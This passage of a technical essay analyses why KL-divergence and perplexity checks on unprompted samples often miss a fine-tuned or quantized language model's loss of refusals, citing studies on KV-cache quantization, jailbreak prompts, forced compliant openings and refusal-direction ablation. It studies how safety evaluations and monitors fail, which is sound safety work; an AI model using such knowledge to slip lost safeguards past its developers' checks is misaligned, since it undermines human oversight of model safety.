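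1 − (1 − e)^m.

This reaches 95% when m is about 3/e, because ln 20 is about 3. With e = 0.001, that is about 3,000 samples. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for 99%.

The size of the loss makes no difference here. If Q still refused 90% of harmful requests, a refusal would have a log-ratio of only 0.085, but any nonzero log-ratio shows that the models differ.

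With 500 samples, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains a harmful request. The estimate and its standard error are then both exactly zero. This result mostly shows that harmful requests are rare in the samples, though it could be mistaken for perfect evidence that P and Q are identical. The 95% upper limit for e in this case is about 0.6%, six times its actual value.

A sample with one harmful request can also be misleading. If P refused that request, the estimate from 500 samples is 0.006 nats, about twice the true value, and its standard error is also 0.006. The usual 95% confidence interval then includes zero, even though the one nonzero log-ratio proves that the models differ. If P refuses every harmful request in the sample, the estimate divided by its standard error is about the square root of the number of harmful requests, so the interval excludes zero only if there are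 at least four.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general problem with sampling from a fixed distribution. Samples show how common each behaviour is but contain too little information about the rare ones. *PosteriorBench* (2026) adds that a model handles many more requests after release than its testers sent, so behaviours too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use.

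### If the rest of the model has drifted too

A fine-tuned or compressed model normally differs from the original on ordinary texts as well, so a nonzero log-ratio is no longer evidence of lost refusals. Someone who looks only at the total has to tell whether it is 0.0028 nats higher than it would be with the refusals intact. The number of samples this takes depends on how much the log-ratio varies between ordinary texts.

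If many tokens each contribute a little to a text's log-ratio L, then L is roughly normally distributed, and its variance must be about twice its mean. The reason is again that Q(x)/P(x), or e^(−L), averages one over texts from P. If L is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−L) is

exp( −μ + σ²/2 ),

which equals one only if σ² = 2μ. Since μ is the KL divergence, the variance is twice the divergence. The earlier approximation required P and Q to be close, but this one holds for any divergence as long as the log-ratios are normal.

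*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) states the same relationship for a method that protects personal data by adding normally distributed noise to a calculation. Results from Amini and colleagues suggest it can also hold for language models. Their divergence of 6.76 nats implies a standard deviation of √(2 × 6.76) ≈ 3.7 for a single text, and their measurements imply about 3.6.

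With 2 nats of background drift, the log-ratio of a single text has a variance of 4 and so a standard deviation of 2 nats, about 700 times the contribution of the lost refusals.

To keep false alarms at 5%, the test raises the alarm only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors away from the expected background. For 80% power, the true total has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because a normal variable is above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. The extra 0.00284 nats must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

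0.00284 = 2.8 × √(4/m), so m = 2.8² × 4 / 0.00284² ≈ 3.9 million.

A test for increases only can use a threshold of 1.64 standard errors, which reduces the number of samples needed by about a fifth.

The number of samples needed is proportional to the background drift. With 0.02 nats of drift, the variance is 0.04 and about 39,000 samples are enough. The lost refusals add a variance of about 0.009 per text, which is negligible compared with a variance of 4 but could raise the 39,000 to as much as 48,000. With the 8 nats of drift in the earlier example of shifted user messages and responses, noticing the loss takes about 16 million samples.

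A smaller loss is much harder to detect. If refusals fall from 98% to 90%, the conditional KL for harmful requests is

0.98 ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.051 nats,

and the contribution to the total is 0.000051 nats. This is about 55 times smaller than in the running example, so it takes about 55² ≈ 3,000 times as many samples. With 2 nats of background drift, that is about 12 billion. Xu and colleagues generated 4 million conversations, so 3.9 million samples are expensive but possible. Twelve billion samples of 350 tokens would be more than 4 trillion tokens.

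The table shows how the number of samples depends on e. The column without background drift gives the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one harmful request, and the other two give the number needed for 80% power.

| Share e | No background drift | 2 nats of background, refusals fall to 5% | 2 nats of background, refusals fall to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 39,000 | 120 million |
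| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3.9 million | 12 billion |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 390 million | 1.2 trillion |

Without background drift, the number of samples needed grows as 1/e, because the sample only has to include a harmful request. With background drift, it grows as 1/e², because the contribution of the lost refusals shrinks in proportion to e while the noise from ordinary texts stays the same. If e halves, the standard error must halve too, which takes four times as many samples.

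All the figures with background drift assume that someone knows the background exactly, but in practice nobody does. If a developer believes the background is 2 nats when it is actually 1.9972, the loss of refusals brings the total to 2.0000, and the model appears intact. This 0.14% error hides the loss completely, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

A developer could measure the background drift on a model that had been through the same fine-tuning but kept its refusals. But a developer who had such a model could compare Q with it directly. The two would agree on ordinary texts, so there would be no background drift.

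### The fewest samples any test could need

A test that uses the samples differently might need fewer than 3.9 million, but a lower limit applies to every test that uses only unprompted samples. The limit comes from comparing two versions of Q that are identical except that one has kept its refusals and the other has lost them. A useful test must distinguish between them.

Power minus the false-alarm rate is the difference between the probabilities of an alarm under the two versions, so it can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between their samples. Since power is one minus the miss rate,

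false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

For a single text, TV is at most e, because the two versions write the same things except after a harmful request. Srivastava proves that for m independent texts, 1 − TV is at least (1 − e)^m. The proof generates texts in pairs, one from each version, using shared randomness so that the texts in each pair differ with probability at most e. The chance that the texts match in all m pairs is then at least (1 − e)^m, and when they do, no test can distinguish the versions.

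With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the error rates add up to 0.25. The number of samples, m, must therefore satisfy 0.999^m ≤ 0.25, so m must be at least 1,386, or about 1,400. Scoring texts from P under both versions does not lower this minimum, because the scores also differ only for texts with a harmful request.

The limit assumes that the two versions respond completely differently to harmful requests. Srivastava also considers versions that differ only partly. In the running example, the refusal rates differ by 93 percentage points, so if the versions word their refusals and compliant answers the same way, TV is 0.00093 per text. A test that uses only the text Q writes then needs at least 1,490 samples.

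The gap between 1,400 and 3.9 million comes from averaging over ordinary texts. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best trade-off between false alarms and misses comes from a threshold on the log-ratio between the two distributions being compared. Here, these are the versions of Q with and without refusals. Both give the same probability to every ordinary text, so ordinary texts have a log-ratio of zero and add no noise. KL(P||Q) instead uses the log-ratio between P and Q, which is well suited to testing whether Q differs from P at all, but a fine-tuned model is already known to differ.

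The limit doesn't apply to someone who can write harmful requests. Srivastava proves a similar limit for testers who choose their own inputs, but for the worst case, where the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour are scattered at random among all possible inputs. Harmful requests are easy to write, although a secret phrase that activates a backdoor might be nearly as hard to find as the inputs in that worst case.

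### What a better estimator can't do

Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact next-token divergence, usually reduces the noise. The law of total variance shows how far this can go. It splits the variance of the log-ratio into two parts:

Var(log-ratio) = variance, over contexts, of the average log-ratio in each context
+ average, over contexts, of the variance within each context.

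Without background drift, the average log-ratio is 2.84 for a harmful request and zero for everything else, so the variance between contexts is 0.001 × 0.999 × 2.84² ≈ 0.0081. The variance within harmful requests is 0.92, but only 1 sample in 1,000 contains one, so this adds 0.0009 to the total. If the first token of the response determines whether the model refuses or complies, Rao-Blackwellization removes the 0.0009. The other 0.0081, about 90% of the total, remains because it comes from whether a sample contains a harmful request.

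With 500 samples, the Rao-Blackwell estimate still has a 61% chance of being exactly zero. Even with the exact conditional KL for every sampled context, it would take about 100,000 samples to estimate the contribution of the lost refusals with a standard error of 10%.

Background drift leaves more noise to remove. Amini and colleagues measured a drop in variance of roughly half, and a similar drop here would reduce the samples needed from 3.9 million to about 1.8 million.

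Ordinary evaluations have the same limitation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggests reducing noise by sampling several answers to each question or by using next-token probabilities. Both methods make the result for each question more precise, but neither adds new questions.

Training or steering a model may make it produce the rare cases more often, but the training methods need examples of those cases. *PosteriorBench* compares methods for generating texts that show a rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the original model until it has enough examples and then fine-tunes the model on them. For a harmful request with e = 0.001, each example would take 1,000 samples on average.

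### What a change in the total means

Even if there are enough samples to detect that the total is 0.0028 nats higher than expected, the total alone doesn't show what changed. The model may have lost its refusals, or it may have gone from opening half of its responses with "Hello" and half with "Hi" to using "Hello" 46.25% of the time. Either change adds 0.0028 nats, and many other combinations of changes would too, because the total is a sum over all contexts.

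Changes can also cancel. Fine-tuning might remove refusals but also bring the model's style slightly closer to P's than the developer expected, leaving the total divergence equal to the expected background.

Tests that use other measures have the same difficulty. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on programming data, then tested it on Wikipedia passages unrelated to programming. After one pass through the training data, their test detected the fine-tuning with more than 50% power. A positive result showed that the model had changed, but did not indicate that programming was the cause.

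*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applied one test to models fine-tuned on either Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, or BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions and answers. The test detected both kinds of fine-tuning within the first pass through the data. This sensitivity helps a customer check whether a provider has secretly altered a model, but is less useful to a developer who altered the model on purpose and wants to know whether it is still safe.

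### Looking at individual texts

The log-ratio of each text is available, so instead of relying on the average, a developer could read the texts with the largest log-ratios and see what they have in common.

This works well if the background drift is small. With a drift of 0.02 nats, ordinary log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a refusal with a log-ratio of 2.98 is about 15 standard deviations above the mean. One harmful request in the sample is then enough to reveal the loss, so about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of finding it. Using the average takes 39,000 samples for 80% power.

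At 2 nats, the refusal is much harder to spot. If harmful requests have the same background drift as other texts, a typical refusal has a log-ratio of about 5, and about 7% of ordinary texts have a higher one. For every harmful request, the developer would have to read around 70 texts, most of which have large log-ratios for unrelated reasons.

Ranking single tokens instead of whole texts is more promising. The next-token divergence is 2.84 nats at the token that decides between refusing and complying, while 2 nats of background divergence spread over 350 tokens average 0.006 nats per token. But a change of style can also be concentrated in one token, for example if Q opens with "Certainly" where P would open with "Sure". If 5% of ordinary responses contain such a token, there are 50 such responses for every harmful request.

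Grouping the samples by topic helps even more. If a developer uses a classifier to pick out the harmful requests and averages only those, the loss of refusals raises the average by 2.84 nats instead of 0.0028. With 2 nats of background drift in this group, about five harmful requests give 80% power, though the normal approximation is rough for so few texts. Finding five takes about 5,000 unprompted samples, compared with 3.9 million without grouping. To detect a fall in refusals to 90%, grouping reduces the number of samples needed from 12 billion to about 12 million. The number again grows as 1/e because ordinary texts no longer add noise.

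However, the developer has to know which group to look at. A developer who doesn't know could use a program to sort 3,000 samples by subject into 50 groups of 60. The three or so harmful requests would probably end up in different groups, such as chemistry or finance. Each would raise its group's average by about 0.05 nats, well below that average's standard error of 0.26. Testing all 50 groups would also produce two or three false alarms on average if each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

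Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, deal with the false alarms by testing each difference they find. They group prompts by topic and have both models answer the same ones. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes how the two models differ. Another language model then uses the description to judge which model wrote responses that the first one hadn't read. They keep only the descriptions that pass this test, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

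This method can identify what has changed. After ten facts in a Llama model were edited, including one about the capital of Albania, the method showed that the model often drifted into writing about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. A standard benchmark of yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

But the results depend heavily on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 descriptions passed. With prompts to complete passages about particular people and things, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, and these showed that the model now gave more incomplete or incorrect answers. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because it examines typical responses.

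Unprompted samples make this problem worse, because they include harmful requests only if the model happens to write some. A developer who already knows that refusals matter most can write harmful requests and send them to both models, instead of waiting for the 1 sample in 1,000 that contains one.

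## What experiments show about drift measures and lost behaviours

According to the calculations so far, a drift estimate from unprompted samples will usually fail to reveal that a model has lost its refusals. A direct experiment would estimate KL(P||Q) from unprompted samples for many modified models, measure how often each one refuses harmful requests, and check whether the two are correlated. A limited search found no such study. Bansal and Sanghavi used unprompted samples only to prevent forgetting and never tested refusals. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some researchers have compared KL with the loss of other abilities, and others have compared refusal rates with other measures of drift.

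Fine-tuned models lose behaviours often enough for it to be a concern. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. It also compares three methods (ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a KL penalty, and reinforcement learning) and tests refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

### KL on the new task and forgetting

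The best evidence that KL divergence tracks forgetting comes from Shenfeld and colleagues. They fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They varied the training settings, and trained some copies on example answers and others by reinforcement learning. They measured KL(P||Q) on prompts from the new task, and forgetting as the drop in score on six unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

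The relationship was even closer in a toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognize images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. When the image showed an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They measured forgetting on the clothing images, and KL on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL in the other direction explained 93%, total variation distance 80%, and measures of how far the weights had moved between 34% and 58%.

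The researchers also calculated which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. A network trained on those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which in turn forgot less than networks trained on arbitrary correct labels. This suggests that drift helps cause forgetting, at least in the toy network.

The chain rule doesn't guarantee these results. The KL on mathematics prompts predicted how much a model had forgotten on other tasks, even though it covered only the model's responses to those prompts. This is probably because all of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, so training that greatly changes its mathematics answers tends to change other behaviours too. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't have a full explanation. If refusals follow the same pattern, models that drift further will also tend to lose more of them, even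 when drift is measured without harmful requests.

But this study doesn't show whether refusals follow the pattern. Its six benchmarks cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and none of them tests refusals. The trend across many models is also a weak predictor for any one of them. If forgetting had a standard deviation of 10 points across models, an R² of 0.71 would mean that predictions from the curve were typically off by about 5 points. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They may be right, but some of it could be real differences in what each model lost.

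The pattern may also hold only for models changed by ordinary training. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a targeted change to a model's internal activations can remove most refusals while the divergence stays relatively low.

### A less consistent result

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, checked the relationship on models that had to learn new facts from documents. The documents were either 5,000 invented news-style passages or 3,226 biomedical texts. For two models, they measured the average KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with the drop in scores for instruction following and mathematics:

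| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means the versions that drifted further tended to forget less. However, each figure comes from only six fine-tuned versions of the model. With six points, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these is. A 95% confidence interval for −0.55 runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.47, so the true correlation could well be positive. It is unlikely to be as high as 0.84, though, which is the correlation an R² of 0.71 would imply if the relationship were a straight line.

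Training on the biomedical texts also caused less forgetting. The fine-tuned versions of Llama lost at most 10 points on instruction following, compared with up to 20 after training on the news passages. A correlation is harder to see when the outcomes are all similar. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small. Their result is better evidence that the relationship varies between settings than that it is ever truly negative.

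They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics score by about half, from 49.85 to 24.47, but only lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 53.69 to 52.25. Both results came from the same model, with the same divergence from the original, so no single drift figure could have predicted both.

The skills that declined most were generally those that had improved most in the training after pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured that improvement by comparing each chat model with its pretrained-only version. The improvement's correlation with the subsequent loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Chat models also learn to refuse during this later training, so refusals might be unusually fragile, but the study didn't test them.

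### How perplexity relates to KL divergence

Developers often check a compressed model by measuring its perplexity on a fixed text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p) over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is closely related to the log-ratio:

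ln( perplexity of Q / perplexity of P ) = average over the tokens of ( ln P(token) − ln Q(token) ).

Suppose we take the log-probability that model P assigns to each token of a text, subtract the log-probability that model Q assigns to it, and average the differences. If the text is a large sample from P, this average estimates the KL divergence per token, KL(P‖Q). If the text comes from somewhere else, such as Wikipedia, the average measures only how much better P predicts that text than Q does, and gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others.

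For example, suppose "tea" and "coffee" follow a certain phrase equally often in the test text. P gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, while Q does the reverse. Both models have a perplexity of 2.5 on these words, so the ratio of their perplexities is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The KL divergence between them, however, is 0.83 nats.

The divergence that Nikolić and colleagues calculate on Wikipedia passages doesn't have this problem, because it averages full next-token divergences, which are never negative and so can't cancel out.

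Perplexity also makes drift look small. A 3% rise is only about 0.03 nats per token (ln 1.03), but if the text came from P, this would be a divergence of about 10 nats over 350 tokens, more than the background drift in any of the earlier examples.

### Refusals lost with perplexity nearly unchanged

Several groups have tested whether compressed models with good perplexity still refuse harmful requests. One kind of compression applies to the KV cache. As a model generates text, each layer stores two vectors in this cache for every earlier token, the key and the value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache can become very large, so engineers store its numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The model's weights stay the same.

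Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the harmful requests it refused with an uncompressed cache and counted how many it complied with when using a quantized one. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of these requests, although its perplexity rose by only 3%.

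This is the clearest published example of what a check on ordinary text can miss, but results for the other models were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already increased 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so anyone monitoring perplexity would have noticed a problem. Gemma-2-9B kept its refusals down to 3 bits, then lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits, where its perplexity also became much worse. Unlike Mistral, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity rose to 31.0. DeepSeek-7B lost 51.6% of its refusals at 3 bits, but the paper describes its perplexity both as diverging and as nearly flat.

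The paper's general claim that perplexity cannot detect these collapses is too strong, because perplexity gave a correct warning for Qwen and Gemma, though it gave a false alarm for Llama and no useful warning for Mistral. The number of bits didn't reliably predict the loss of refusals either. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache, but 7.1% and 30.3% with two 8-bit formats in vLLM.

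Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou explain the Mistral result geometrically. Refusing depends on a few directions among the thousands of dimensions in a model's internal activations, while perplexity reflects all of them. If those few directions carry a weaker signal than average, rounding noise can obscure it before doing much harm elsewhere. They estimate that these directions are 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive to the noise, but the estimate assumes that their signal is weaker.

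Part of the explanation may simply be that perplexity also averages over contexts, and ordinary text contains few harmful requests. Suppose Mistral originally refused 98% of harmful requests, as P does in the running example. Losing 15.2% of its refusals would leave it refusing about 83%, and the conditional KL on those requests would be 0.12 nats. If 1 in 1,000 texts contained such a request, this would add only 0.00012 nats to the average KL per text. A 3% rise in perplexity, on 350-token texts sampled from P, would correspond to a drift almost 90,000 times as large.

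Mistral's drift was therefore small only by the usual standards for perplexity. The result shows that developers can overlook lost refusals at a level of drift they would normally accept, but not that refusals can disappear when KL(P||Q) is close to zero.

### Quality scores that rise while refusals fall

Developers also check compressed models by scoring the quality of their answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good scores can justify skipping a safety test. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters and 45 quantized versions of them, whose weights are stored in fewer bits. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference text. A language model judged whether each response to a harmful request was a refusal.

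In ten of the 45 versions, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points although BERTScore rose or fell by no more than about 2 points. These are five of them (GPTQ and AWQ are methods that choose the rounded weights with the help of sample data):

| Model | Quantization | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.21 | −55.45 |
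| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K, roughly 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.26 | −12.27 |

Seven of the eleven GPTQ and AWQ versions were in this group. The judge found no change in refusals of more than 3 points in any of the 22 versions with milder quantization (Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, which use roughly 8 to 4 bits). A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. All ten versions in the dangerous group stayed there under its labels, but no humans checked the labels.

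Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the quantized versions of a model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. A developer who sees quality and safety fall together in one model could therefore be wrong to expect the same in another.

None of these quality measures is a KL divergence, and KL might have responded where they did not. BERTScore is higher for answers closer to the reference, so it can rise when a model improves, whereas KL increases with any change. The increase of 8.49 points suggests that Llama-3.2-1B's answers had changed considerably, so the KL on ordinary prompts would probably have been large too, whether the model had only improved its answers or had also stopped refusing.

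### Equal amounts of drift, different effects on refusals

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a measure of drift that is much closer to KL. The original model, P, answered 200 harmless prompts, and both models scored the answers. The difference in their average −ln(probability) is the average log-ratio per token on text generated by P. This would estimate the conditional KL per token if the answers were random samples, but Kaya generally used greedy decoding, which leaves out less likely responses, as top-p sampling can.

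The study tested refusals in two ways. In the first, which Kaya calls a forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue from there. In the second, it received 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, and wrote the whole reply itself. These are some of the results, with the changes in compliance in percentage points:

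| Model and version | Drift, nats per token | Compliance, forced start | Compliance, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 (another 4-bit format) | 0.265 | −0.7 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, standard 4-bit | 0.138 | −1.6 | +3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard 4-bit | 0.038 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, half the rounding error | 0.005 | – | −5.8 |

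Only the changes of +6.2, −10.3 and −5.8 are clearly more than chance. Drift doesn't predict where they occur. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B drifted by almost the same amount, but only Qwen2.5-3B complied more often after a forced start. Its MXFP4 version drifted nearly twice as far without any significant change in behaviour. Llama-3.2-3B drifted least of the three standard 4-bit models and had the largest change in behaviour.

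The drift in the last row of the table, 0.005 nats per token, would probably pass any perplexity check, but this model had become more likely to refuse. The standard 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, by 5.7 points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The only clear loss of refusals was in Qwen2.5-3B, where the drift of 0.144 nats per token corresponds to a 15% increase in perplexity. A drift check would catch that increase, so Kaya's study contains no clear loss of refusals that such a check would miss.

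The size of that loss is also uncertain. The language model that judged the replies found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's continuations and 24.2% of the 4-bit model's, an increase of 6.2 points. Kaya's labels on a sample of replies gave an increase of 19.4 points, with a confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya and the judge model often disagreed about replies that had started to comply when they reached the 128-token limit.

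### Why a small drift can hide a larger change in behaviour

Kaya tested whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. Quantization adds a rounding error E to the model's weights W. Kaya built some models with the error reversed (W − E) and others with random errors of the same size. These models had similar or somewhat larger drift, but the six random versions of each model changed compliance by an average of only +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the error changed compliance by −3.0 points for Qwen and +3.7 for Llama, in the opposite direction to quantization. Neither of these two changes is significant on its own, but both reversed models' results differ clearly from those of the quantized models.

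KL divergence has no sign, so it can't distinguish a change that makes a model refuse less from one that makes it refuse more. It also doesn't scale in proportion to the change in behaviour. When Kaya halved Llama's rounding error, the drop in compliance shrank from 10.3 to 5.8 points, a little over half its earlier size, while KL divergence fell from 0.038 to 0.005 nats per token, about an eighth of its earlier value.

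Something like this is expected mathematically, because KL(P||Q) is at its minimum when Q equals P, so its slope there is zero. If the weights change by a small multiple a of some fixed error, the divergence therefore grows roughly as a². A refusal rate isn't normally at a minimum in the original model, so it changes roughly in proportion to a. Halving a then roughly halves the effect on refusals and divides the divergence by about four. Pinsker's inequality reflects the same relationship, because it uses the square root of the divergence to limit the change in probability.

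Kaya's measurements fit this only approximately. Doubling the rounding error increased the drift about sixfold instead of fourfold in both models, perhaps because the doubled error is no longer small. The drift measure also isn't exactly KL. But the general point holds for any smooth change to the weights, so a developer who reduces the drift to a hundredth may reduce the effect on refusals only to a tenth.

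### Individual replies and overall rates

An almost undetectable drift can also change many individual replies without affecting the refusal rate. Kaya's 8-bit versions of the three models differed from the originals by no more than 0.002 nats per token. After a forced start, 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies were identical to the originals'. The judge's verdict changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, but about as many replies became harmful as stopped being harmful. With greedy decoding, a tiny change in probability can replace one token, and all the text after it may then differ.

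Some of Mistral's 15.2% loss could be random flips, because Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou counted only the refusals that turned into compliance and not the changes in the other direction. But the simulated 8-bit cache flipped 0.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, and a 4-bit cache flipped 0.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Random flips therefore seem to be much rarer for plain harmful requests than after a forced start, and most of Mistral's loss is probably real.

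Results for one quantized model may not apply even to another with the same name. Kadadekar found that GPTQ reduced refusals in Llama-3.2-3B by 20.91 points, but in Kaya's study, a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a compliance rate on jailbreak prompts 5.2 points lower than the original's. The studies used different prompts and software, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Both studies found little effect from the Q4_K_M format.

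### KL measured on prompts about safety

The main weakness of unprompted samples is that they rarely contain harmful requests, and measuring KL on such requests removes it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) does this for models trained to write out their reasoning. It reports the conditional KL(P||Q) separately for several kinds of prompt, including prompts meant to provoke toxic language and both ordinary and jailbreak versions of ethics questions.

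On prompts unlike the training data, the divergences ranged from single digits to hundreds of nats, depending on the models and the prompts. Training a model to reason changed it much more than ordinary instruction training did, and fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning had the largest effect. The paper suggests that this is partly because the reasoning is long, so small differences per token add up.

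Background drift is therefore still a problem on the right prompts. If two models differ by 0.05 nats per token in how they word their reasoning, this difference contributes 100 nats to the KL divergence over a 2,000-token response. Losing refusals in the running example adds 2.84 nats. If the log-ratios are normally distributed with a variance of twice the mean, detecting that addition with 80% power would take about 190 responses, and only if the developer already knew that the background was exactly 100 nats. Counting refusals would reveal the fall from 98% to 5% within a few dozen responses.

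A large divergence on harmful requests does not prove that a model refuses less often, since it may still refuse every time after generating different reasoning. A very small divergence, however, limits how much the refusal rate on those prompts can have changed.

### Changes in the first few tokens

Background drift matters less if the developer measures only the part of the response where refusals are decided. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which Kaya cites, locates refusal mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. With a background of 0.05 nats per token, the first five tokens contribute only 0.25 nats, so a loss of refusals that adds 2.84 nats there would be easy to see.

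*SafeCOMM* (2025) measured the token-by-token divergence between models fine-tuned on telecommunications data and base models with no safety training, using harmful requests about telecommunications as prompts. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. According to the paper, this shows that safety training mainly affects the opening of a response, so a model may start with "I cannot" and still go on to help.

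A high divergence is desirable here because the comparison is with an unsafe model. A model that had lost all its refusals would have behaved like the base model from the first token. The paper also restores a model's safety and compares the result with the original safety-trained chat model, the same pairing used to measure KL between P and Q. These two models matched closely from the first tokens on.

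But the change doesn't always appear in the first token. When Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compared replies before and after quantizing the cache, Qwen2.5-7B's replies always differed from the first token onward, while Mistral-7B's began to differ anywhere from the 1st to the 31st token. Checking only the first token would therefore have been least reliable for Mistral-7B, and perplexity also failed to reveal that model's loss of refusals. In models that reason before answering, whether the model refuses or complies can be determined much later, perhaps after thousands of tokens.

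Whether drift reveals lost refusals also depends on how it is measured. Kadadekar calculated how much quantization had changed the entropy of the first token's distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The calculation covered only the original, GPTQ and AWQ versions, and the change in entropy did not separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. Entropy can easily miss lost refusals because it ignores which token has which probability. If a model goes from refusing 98% of the time to complying 98% of the time, the entropy does not change, while the KL divergence is 3.74 nats.

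The wording of the openings was more useful. Models that lost more refusals also began their replies in more varied ways, with a correlation of −0.78 between the growth in distinct openings and the change in refusal rate. Kadadekar combined this with three similar features into a score that flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 of the 45. The weights and threshold came from the same 45 versions, so the score may do worse on others. Refitting the weights with one version left out each time gave the same result, but the features and threshold stayed fixed. The score also requires replies to harmful requests.

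Even with harmful requests as prompts, sampling P's replies can miss a loss if those replies never reach the point where the models differ. The original Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with Kaya's harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply itself. When the reply was forced to begin with two tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit version's compliance rate was 6.8 points higher than the original's. The models therefore differ mainly in how they continue an opening that P would hardly ever write.

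KL(P||Q) gives such openings almost no weight. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unprompted samples contains a harmful request and that P starts to comply with 1% of these requests. Then only 1 sample in 100,000 contains such an opening. A rise in harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%, treated as a change in probability, is a divergence of 0.011 nats, so it adds about 0.0000001 nats to the total KL. Even if every prompt were a harmful request, it would add only 0.0001 nats to the conditional KL. To find this loss, a tester has to write the start of the compliant reply and have both models continue it.

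## Choosing the prompts and testing the behaviour directly

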